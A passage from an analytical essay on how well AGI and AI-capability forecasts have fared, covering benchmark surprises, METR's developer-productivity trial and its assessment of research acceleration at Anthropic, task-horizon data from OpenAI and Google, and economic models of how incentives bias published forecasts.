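independent results. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5/3.8, or about 1.3. The tournament's four AI questions have the same problem. If they were independent and the superforecasters unbiased, all four results would beat their medians one time in sixteen. If a single advance in language models decided all four, it would happen half the time. The record is more convincing because the misses span several years and several groups of forecasters, though even these groups read the same news and one another's forecasts.

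Some scores may overstate ability. If test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model can repeat them from memory, and even a forecaster who judged its ability correctly will predict too low a score. FrontierMath has a milder weakness, since a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without proving it. Tests also change. The makers of OSWorld replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 60% forecast and the 72.6% result are partly for different tests.

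ForecastBench shows how a headline result can depend on the test's design. On many of its questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price on those questions, while 442 had done worse. A program with no forecasting skill would therefore do about as well as the superforecasters on these questions if it copied the price.

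But leaked answers cannot explain all the surprises. The mathematical olympiad uses new problems every July, and nobody could leak the solution to an open problem. Faulty questions can also lower scores when correct answers are marked wrong. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified have such errors, too few to account for the crowd's overestimate.

The time between mastering the tests and reaching AGI matters most. Suppose the invented forecaster had expected AI to master FrontierMath at the end of 2030 and reach AGI five years later, at the end of 2035. AI scored 94% in September 2026, more than four years early. If the five-year gap still looks right, the AGI median moves to the autumn of 2031. But if AI succeeded early only because the test was easier than it looked, the gap grows by the same amount and the median stays at the end of 2035. A forecaster who gives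 the two explanations equal weight would choose late 2033.

In mathematics, AI went within a year from solving hard problems with known answers to finding something new. Todd had expected a large gap between the two. AI seems weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that when AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

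Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the difference to benchmark design, since tests marked by machine contain clear-cut tasks and leave out the messier parts of ordinary work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR similarly warned that the index in its study of research speed at Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

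The AI Digest survey allows a rough check of whether underestimating test scores and expecting AGI late came from the same mistake. If they did, people with later AGI dates should have scored worse on the benchmark questions. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, where higher is better, and those with later dates averaged +0.059. The difference could easily be due to chance. Also, 90% of the sample expected such machines by 2040, so the result can't show how people who expect a fifty-year wait would have done.

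Epoch AI illustrates the point with the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. When they compared their views, Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over how much one can infer about AGI from benchmark progress, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

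## Which way forecasts of AI's practical effects have erred

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but forecasts of how much time AI would save at work have erred in both directions. In the most careful experiment, developers and outside experts all expected AI to speed up programming, but it slowed the developers down. By contrast, AI has probably sped up AI research more than forecasters expected, although most of the best evidence for this is confidential.

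### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They completed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, that took two hours on average. They had worked on the software for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

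Each developer listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR fixed the tasks in advance because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several, which makes them look more productive even when they finish no more work.

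METR also described the experiment in detail to economists and machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. The table applies each answer to a task that would take 60 minutes without AI:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | A 60-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
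| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |

The planning fallacy cannot explain this error by itself, since it would shorten a developer's estimates both with AI and without it. The economists and machine-learning experts were not planning their own work, yet their forecasts were even further from the result. They may have relied on earlier experiments, two of which had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. Those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, while the 2025 trial involved large projects that the developers already knew well.

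The developers' belief afterwards is more surprising, because they had timed every task themselves and still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. People can therefore think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warn that the result does not show that AI is useless in other kinds of work or that later models would slow down the same developers.

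METR (2026) revisited the question in its February progress report, with new data on how AI speeds up software developers. Such trials become harder to run once developers dislike working without AI, because some may decline to join or withhold tasks they do not want to risk doing by hand.

Suppose, for example, that ten tasks each take an hour without AI, and that AI cuts five of them to 30 minutes but lengthens the other five to 66 minutes. With AI, all ten take 8 hours instead of 10, a saving of 20%. If the developers keep four of the tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the remaining six take 6 hours either way, and the trial finds no effect. As AI becomes more useful, this kind of trial can increasingly underestimate its benefit.

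Surveys avoid that problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. In May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, and what they expected for March 2027. But it calls surveys flawed, mainly because respondents find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. The developers in the 2025 trial had made this kind of mistake.

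### What forecasters expected of AI research

Many forecasts of early AGI assume that AI will speed up AI research. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experienced AI forecasters and ten superforecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple before 2029.

The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counted as tripling if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

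The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Assuming AI proved better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. A result above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given either group little new information, since many already expected one by 2027. The experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

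The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey asked about extreme events, such as a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability for each was below 0.5%, while the experts' was above 18%. Assuming that progress tripled did not close the gap. The groups were small, however, and only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning.

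According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team also did not expect AI research at Anthropic to accelerate substantially, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR reasoned that each improvement is harder to find than the last and that progress depends heavily on computing power, so researchers would need far more of every other input to raise the overall pace.

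### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

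The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

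In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum reader dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a different pattern. Anthropic's scores may have jumped once when it introduced its larger Mythos models, then grown 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay still thinks progress may recently have reached twice the old rate, but guesses that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The chart includes too few models, with error bars too wide, to show which pattern is correct.

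Even a real acceleration in AI progress could come from a training method that people invented rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onward, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained with a new method to work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

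METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and says other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If research now runs at 1.9 times its former pace, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, the same share gives about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. So his forecast was probably too low, but still within the range METR considers plausible.

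METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, Anthropic may also have hired more researchers or spent more on experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they do not establish how much came from AI. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, according to dprkay, and one called it the biggest factor.

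The pilot survey's question about a tripling remains open. If progress in effective compute ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace in the year to October 2026, it would have to run at four times the 2018–2024 pace in the following year for the two years together to contain six years' growth. The 1.9 figure is not a direct answer, because METR's index measures something different from effective compute and covers one company instead of the whole field.

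### What employees say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal polls in October, employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

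Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. An employee could honestly answer 12 at a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long. Employees who think mainly of the tasks they give to AI may report the twelvefold gain and forget the meetings, decisions and waiting that still take just as long.

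Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* earlier proposed a stricter meaning for such figures. By its definition, a company has a fourfold gain if it would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold gain, and would have expected AGI much sooner if it had.

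The amount of code employees produce has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but in *When AI builds itself* it called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that even so, coding tools alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive. The argument, which others at METR dispute, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

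### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of what might slow further progress. METR says it saw no major obstacle to another twelve months of improvement, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the project and is not confident in that conclusion.

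Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

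METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These precautions make the assessment more trustworthy, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for a conclusion that surprised METR.

The assessment also suggests that Anthropic's earlier public account was too cautious. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up, with a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic had therefore said nothing false, but a reader of the public version could easily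 have imagined a much smaller speed-up.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the public document understated the acceleration. METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have passed the level that Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

### Tasks of minutes, hours or days

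*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reaches a more sceptical conclusion from different data. In September 2026, OpenAI published the share of tasks inside the company that AI completed successfully, sorted by task length, for each month from January to July. Google DeepMind released similar data for one period, and OpenAI extended its series in November. From these figures, Naam estimates that AI's success rate drops below 80% once tasks take longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

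The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reports because Naam adjusts it in AI's favour. Researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, and its software tools sometimes fail, so a failed task doesn't always mean that the model lacked the ability. If 5% of tasks are impossible, for example, an AI system that completes 80% of the possible ones will complete only 76% of all tasks. The task length at which it can complete 80% of possible tasks is therefore the length at which its recorded success rate is 76%. The true share of impossible tasks is uncertain, but Naam says that changing the assumed share would not much affect his conclusions.

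Forecasts based on benchmarks give far longer times. METR's chart of time horizons reached four hours at 80% success with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Forecasters often estimate the horizons of newer models from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since an increase of about five points has gone with a doubling of the horizon. Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

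Such estimates can quickly go beyond what anyone has measured. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6. It converted Mythos Preview's higher index score into 2.86 further doublings, which gave 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours. If the relationship between the index and the horizon weakens for longer tasks, the error grows with every doubling.

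Naam calculates that horizons estimated from the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts the original *AI 2027* scenario's overestimate at more than a hundredfold. But much of this gap comes from comparing two kinds of task. METR measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own researchers' speed, the 33-fold difference could shrink to about threefold.

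*AI 2027* also made its forecast on METR's scale, and it warned that real work might be very different. If the scenario is about 100 times too high for real tasks and the index-based estimate is 33 times too high, the scenario is only about three times as high as that estimate. On METR's scale, the forecast would then be too optimistic by between one and two doublings, or roughly six months if horizons double every four months, which is a much smaller error than a hundredfold one.

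The same forecast would have been further off about what AI could do without supervision in a real office. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings and a 100-fold gap nearly seven, so at one doubling every four months, AI would need some 20 to 27 months to close it. Naam doubts that the gap is closing at all, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

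OpenAI's researchers may have been giving newer models harder work, however. As models improve, people tend to give them tasks they would previously have done themselves. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 70% to 90% on routine half-hour tasks and from 30% to 50% on difficult ones. If researchers switch from all routine tasks to half routine and half difficult, the recorded success rate stays at 70%, even though the model has improved at both kinds of task. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to measure new models on a fixed set of its real tasks.

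### How AI can fail often and still save time

Naam's figures and METR's could both be right, because AI can speed up research without completing long tasks reliably. Suppose a task would take a researcher 120 minutes, AI completes it half the time, and the researcher needs 20 minutes to describe the task and check the result. The researcher still has to do the task half the time, so the average is 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes, a third less than without AI. AI is worth trying here if its chance of success is above 20/120, or about 17%. An 80% horizon excludes tasks on which AI fails fairly often but still saves time.

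The time spent checking matters just as much. If describing the task, waiting for AI and checking its work take 83 minutes instead of 20, the average in the same model rises to 143 minutes, which is 19% longer than working without AI and matches the slowdown METR measured in 2025. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict how often AI will succeed and still be wrong about whether it will save time.

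Naam's measure misses this partial help, and METR's index misses work that is hard to grade. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own. METR notes that its estimate could be too low as well as too high, since there is evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

The two measures also test different forecasts. METR's assessment, which has a wide margin of error, supports a prediction that AI would make research at one company twice as fast by late 2026. The data from OpenAI and Google are strong evidence against a prediction that AI would by then work unsupervised for days on ordinary research tasks. *AI 2027* made both kinds of prediction, because it forecast that AI would speed up research by taking over more and more of it.

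## Whether incentives push published dates earlier or later

A published date can be wrong because the forecaster was mistaken or had a reason to publish a date they didn't believe. Economists have studied such reasons for decades in forecasts of growth and company profits, which can be checked every year. They found that some forecasters benefit from agreeing with the consensus and others from departing from it.

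### Staying close to the crowd

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who want to look capable may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. In its model, capable managers tend to see the same truth while the rest see unrelated noise, so a manager who agrees with a colleague looks capable even when both turn out to be wrong. Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* sums up the motive as "share the blame".

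In a comment published in 2000, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that people can herd even if able managers do not tend to see the same thing. Suppose two forecasters must say whether AGI will come early or late, and everyone initially thinks late is 60% likely. Half of all forecasters are able and read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, while the others read it correctly 50% of the time. A forecaster of unknown ability is therefore right 65% of the time.

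The first forecaster's evidence points to late, and her saying so raises the chance of late to 74%. The second forecaster's evidence points to early and exactly cancels hers, so he is back at 60% for late. If readers assume that he reports his own evidence, they will think he is 62% likely to be able if he proves right and 29% if he proves wrong. His expected rating is 48% if he says "late" and 42% if he says "early", so he says "late". He does think late is more likely, so he isn't lying, but readers now count two experts for late when their evidence is evenly split.

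A forecaster may also shade a date toward the consensus with nobody to copy, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed. Suppose the consensus date is 2040 and one forecaster's private evidence points to 2030. An honest forecast weights each by its precision, meaning how reliable it is:

honest date = (τ × private evidence + ν × consensus) / (τ + ν).

If the precisions τ and ν are equal, the honest date is 2035. A reader who expects honesty can infer from that date that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 2030, and will later compare 2030 with what happened. The forecaster expects arrival around 2035, so he would look better informed if the reader thought his evidence had pointed there. He therefore publishes the middle of 2037, halfway between 2035 and the consensus date of 2040. Once readers realize this, they stop taking such dates literally.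 He can then credibly tell them that his evidence pointed to an earlier date than the consensus, but not how much earlier.

Shading a forecast toward the consensus makes the published date later only if the consensus is later than the forecaster's own estimate. Someone whose evidence points to 2045 but whose colleagues all expect AGI in 2028 has the same reason to shade toward 2028.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) reviews studies in which financial analysts herded more when they were inexperienced, when uncertainty was high and when the event was distant. These findings suggest that AGI forecasters would herd a lot, since AGI forecasts are both uncertain and distant, but the theory predicts that uncertainty reduces herding because a vague consensus gives forecasters little to conform to. In a laboratory test reported in *Looking into Crystal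 Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani), people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, though they also behaved in two ways it had not predicted.

### Standing out

Suppose ten forecasters agree that a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 15% chance each of arriving in 2028 and 2036. Only the forecaster whose date is closest becomes famous, and a random draw breaks ties. If all ten predict 2032, each has a 10% chance of becoming famous. If one predicts 2028 instead, her chance rises to 15%, even though she thinks 2032 is nearly five times as likely.

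A second forecaster can get the same 15% by naming 2036. The eight who still name 2032 then have just under 9% each, but none of them gains by moving, because a second person at 2028 would share its 15%. All ten believe the same thing, but readers see dates eight years apart and conclude that the experts disagree.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out the general case. In their model, an employer pays a forecaster for accuracy and for publicity, so that someone who forecasts x can expect to earn

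base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x)/n(x).

Here μ is the average of the shared belief, f(x) is the chance that x proves right, and n(x) is the number of people who forecast it. P is the value of the publicity, and s and b are the weights the employer puts on accuracy and publicity. Everyone forecasts μ if only accuracy counts, but if only publicity counts, forecasters spread out until f(x)/n(x) is the same everywhere, so the distribution of their forecasts matches the shared belief. With a hundred forecasters instead of ten, 15 would name 2028, 70 would name 2032 and 15 would name 2036.

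Most employers care about both accuracy and fame. In the example with ten people, moving a forecast from 2032 to 2028 adds 4² = 16 to the expected squared error and five percentage points to the chance of fame. The move is worthwhile only if fame is worth more than 16/0.05, or 320, times the penalty for a one-year miss. A consultant whose business depends on publicity might value fame that highly, but a bank's in-house economist probably would not.

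Laster and colleagues found this pattern in twenty years of American growth forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the average forecast, and independent forecasters strayed furthest. The average was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, so straying from it usually made a forecast less accurate. But the press named the winners and seldom the worst performers. When the president nominated the forecaster Laurence Meyer to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast.

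When coverage is uneven in this way, a forecaster loses little by naming a bold date and being wrong. A forecaster who gives 2028 a 15% chance and cares only about fame gains on average from naming that year if a miss would take away less than 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the fame a hit would add. Vague definitions reduce the loss from a miss further, because a forecaster who named 2028 for "AGI" can argue in 2029 that it has arrived.

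Marinovic and colleagues estimated how much forecasters exaggerate, using growth forecasts that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. An honest forecaster would have given private information a weight of about 0.13, but the forecasters gave it about 0.27. If common knowledge implied 3% growth and a forecaster's own analysis implied 6%, the honest forecast would be 3.4% and the typical published one 3.8%. They concluded that competition influenced forecasts much more than the wish to look safe did. However, they assumed that everyone started from the same belief, and they note that forecasters who sincerely overrated their own analysis would have produced the same pattern.

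Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tried to separate the two explanations. They found that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters gave too little weight to news they had all seen, such as the previous round's average forecast, and too much to their other information. Someone who merely overreacts to news should overreact to every kind. They then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts, which the public sees only five years later, and found no such pattern. This comparison is more persuasive than the survey result alone, because forecasters who are sincerely overconfident in their own models could also neglect shared news. But it is imperfect because the Federal Reserve's staff may differ from private forecasters in skill as well as in motives.

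Gemmi and Valchev estimate that economists' true beliefs are 20–80% less spread out than their published forecasts. If AI forecasters exaggerated to the same degree, a published disagreement of twenty years would reflect a real one of four to sixteen years. Nobody has estimated this for AI forecasters, and many of their disagreements about method are surely sincere.

Neither herding nor exaggeration makes a whole group's forecasts too early on average. Exaggeration moves a date earlier or later depending on whether the forecaster's own evidence points to a date before or after the consensus. A one-sided error requires either a motive to publish dates in that direction or a filter that hides forecasts in the opposite direction.

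### How unbiased forecasters can leave an early record

Journalists have a reason to quote the earliest date, because "AGI in 2028" is more newsworthy than "AGI in 2050". Suppose honest forecasters' dates follow a bell curve centered on 2032, with a standard deviation of two years, and 2032 turns out to be right. The earliest of ten such dates will be about 2029 on average, and the earliest of a hundred will be about 2027. The headline date therefore gets earlier as more people publish forecasts, even though none of them is biased and the average forecast doesn't change.

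Career choice also pushes published dates earlier, because someone who expects AGI within ten years has more reason to study it than someone who expects it in fifty. Suppose half of 1,000 computer scientists expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2055, for an average of 2045. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second go on to work on AGI, the new field has 150 people who expect it in 2035 and 50 who expect it in 2055, for an average of 2040. A journalist who asks only people in that field will hear an average date five years earlier than the profession as a whole would give.

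Surveys add another filter, though probably a weaker one, because people with some views may be more likely to respond. If half of researchers expect 2035 and half expect 2055, the true average is 2045, but if 12% of the first group and 8% of the second respond, the survey average is 2043. The overall response rate would be 10%, the same as in AI Impacts' latest survey. However, that survey probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which may have made its dates later.

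These filters can operate without anyone being dishonest, and they could explain much of the impression that "experts" always expect AI soon. They cannot explain why a particular named person gave an early date, which requires looking at what that person stood to gain.

### What company heads have said

Marinovic and colleagues cite research that attributes stock analysts' overly favourable forecasts to their employers' desire for investment-banking business and trading commissions, and to the analysts' need for information from the firms they cover. Analysts with a history of optimism also had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. When Marinovic and colleagues added a reward for optimism to their own model, the bias grew as the forecaster's private information improved and shrank as public information improved. The head of an AI company is an extreme case because they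 have excellent private information that outsiders can barely check.

Company heads do gain from early dates. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 will pay more for a leading developer than one who expects it in 2050, and an engineer will work harder to join it. But their past statements do not all fit that motive:

- Elon Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. He was wrong, since in early 2025 AI tools were still slowing down the programmers in METR's trial. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had not yet founded his own AI company, xAI, and he meant the remark as a warning. Fundraising explains it poorly, although his car company, Tesla, was selling software it called self-driving.
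- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that September it was not true of the software industry as a whole. This was a forecast about a product that Anthropic sells.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that his most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and his mean date 2028. In a 2023 interview he still gave AGI an even chance by 2028. The most likely year has passed, while the mean date has not come due.

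Legg's record is the best evidence of sincerity among these. When he published his dates, DeepMind was a little-known start-up and few people took such forecasts seriously. He kept to them through a decade in which his employer, the AI industry and the public mood all changed. If he had chosen them to please investors, he would probably have revised them as investors' views changed. This shows only that he believed his dates, which could still be too early.

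Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and its situation in late 2026 shows how motives can conflict. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. A company about to do this would like investors to believe that its models are improving quickly. Yet in September Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

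Amodei's call for a slowdown is weak evidence that he believes his own early dates. A slowdown that binds every company hurts Anthropic less than one it undertakes alone, and warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises it. The risk report, by contrast, erred toward caution, which a desire to promote AI would not explain. But its readers included officials and critics who might be alarmed by a doubled pace of research, so Anthropic had a motive to be cautious. The company may also have been waiting for firmer evidence. A company can therefore have reasons to give investors earlier dates and regulators later ones, so its dates are likely to depend on the audience.

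Self-interest can also bias forecasts without deceit. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the economist Ito, who found that forecasters tended to predict exchange rates that would benefit their employers. Ito called these "wishful expectations" and could not tell whether the forecasters were aware of them. Someone who has spent fifteen years and billions of dollars building AGI may well come to believe that it is close.

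### Reasons to name a later date or none

Researchers outside the companies have risked more by publishing an early date than a late one. Yudkowsky thought that fear of looking foolish kept people quiet about AGI. A university researcher who predicts it within five years risks ridicule from colleagues now and being visibly wrong soon. A date forty years away carries neither risk, because the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it. This pressure is hard to measure because the people it affects don't share their views.

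A survey on a neighbouring subject offers a glimpse of it. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people how likely it was that someone would create a "digital mind", a computer system capable of subjective experience, by 2040. They also asked each participant to guess the median answer of others with the same expertise, and accurate guesses helped to determine participants' pay:

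| Group | Members | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30% | 15% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 percentage points, a gap that chance would rarely produce. One explanation Caviola and Saad consider is social or professional pressure. If people who expect digital minds soon keep that view to themselves, each of them will think it rarer than it is. Participants may also have believed that they had special insight, or that their colleagues were too conservative. Another possibility is that the survey attracted people who expect digital minds soon, in which case the AI experts could have been right about their profession as a whole and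 wrong only about who had answered.

A simpler explanation may be that participants guessed a moderate figure without realizing how much the groups differed. In the table, all four groups guessed between 30% and 42%, although the actual medians ran from 15% to about 50%. This would explain why the forecasters erred in the opposite direction, which pressure to keep quiet about early dates would not. With only seven forecasters, though, that result may be due to chance. The survey is therefore consistent with hidden early beliefs but doesn't show that they exist. Admitting to a belief in conscious machines may also be more embarrassing than naming an early date for AGI, which company heads now do routinely.

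Funders can create pressure too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. An applicant who thought the funder shared this view would have had some reason to play down an earlier forecast of their own.

People in AI safety still argue about how to judge those beliefs. Yudkowsky has been scathing about those who accepted the 2050 date. One defender of Cotra replied to him online that prominent early forecasts, including Anthropic's, may yet prove much too early, and that Cotra deserves credit for resisting them as well as blame if 2050 is too late. Yudkowsky answered that he had named no date himself and had long told people to stop trading dates. The defender said Yudkowsky had implied a date by attacking late dates much more often than early ones and by making a bet about AI that comes due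 in 2030. The defender argued that if an AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied date will look worse than Cotra's stated one.

The defender's point applies to anyone who criticizes forecasts. A critic can influence others' dates by choosing which errors to attack, without publishing a date, and nobody can score that influence later. But the dispute cannot show whether pressure distorted anyone's forecast at Open Philanthropy, because a published report and a colleague's memory do not reveal what the staff believed at the time. Dated internal memos would be better evidence, especially if they gave probabilities.

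### Telling strategy from sincere error

A forecaster's errors alone cannot establish a motive, since sincere mistakes and unequal costs of error can produce similar errors, as Elliott and colleagues showed. Comparing what one person says in different settings is more informative. The Federal Reserve's forecasts, which are released after a delay, are a model for this, and the equivalent at AI companies is the plans they write for their own boards. If a chief executive gives interviewers a date of 2028 while the company's plans assume 2033, the date given in interviews is strategic. A share prospectus is a useful public substitute for these plans, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Forecasts people made before joining a company or after leaving it also help, as in Legg's case.

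Economists' experience suggests that anonymous surveys may not be a good way to measure fear of ridicule. Marinovic and colleagues expected forecasters to exaggerate less when their names were hidden, but forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were more dispersed than those in a survey that printed names. Forecasters often send both surveys the same number, because preparing a second forecast is inconvenient and an editor might notice the difference.

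AI researchers mostly have no prepared number to reuse, so the method could work better with them. An organiser could tell a random half of the participants that their names would appear beside their answers. If the anonymous half gave a median of 2032 and the named half 2038, fear of ridicule or something like it would be adding about six years. If the named half gave the earlier median, a wish for attention would be the more likely cause. The organiser would also need to count how many people in each half declined to answer, since people with unusual views might drop out if they were going to be named.

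Bets are another test of whether forecasters are sincere. Someone who publicly gives AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2028 should be glad to bet $60 against $40 on it, because the expected gain is 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $60, or $10. Refusing proves little, since many people dislike gambling and may expect money to matter less after AGI. Accepting is better evidence if the stake is large compared with what the publicity is worth, since a company head could lose $10,000 on such a bet and still profit from the headline.

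Even a large bet cannot reveal wishful thinking, because people who have convinced themselves of an early date will bet their own money on it. The only remedy is a scored record of their forecasts on questions that resolve sooner.

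## What a revised date costs: the case of AI 2027

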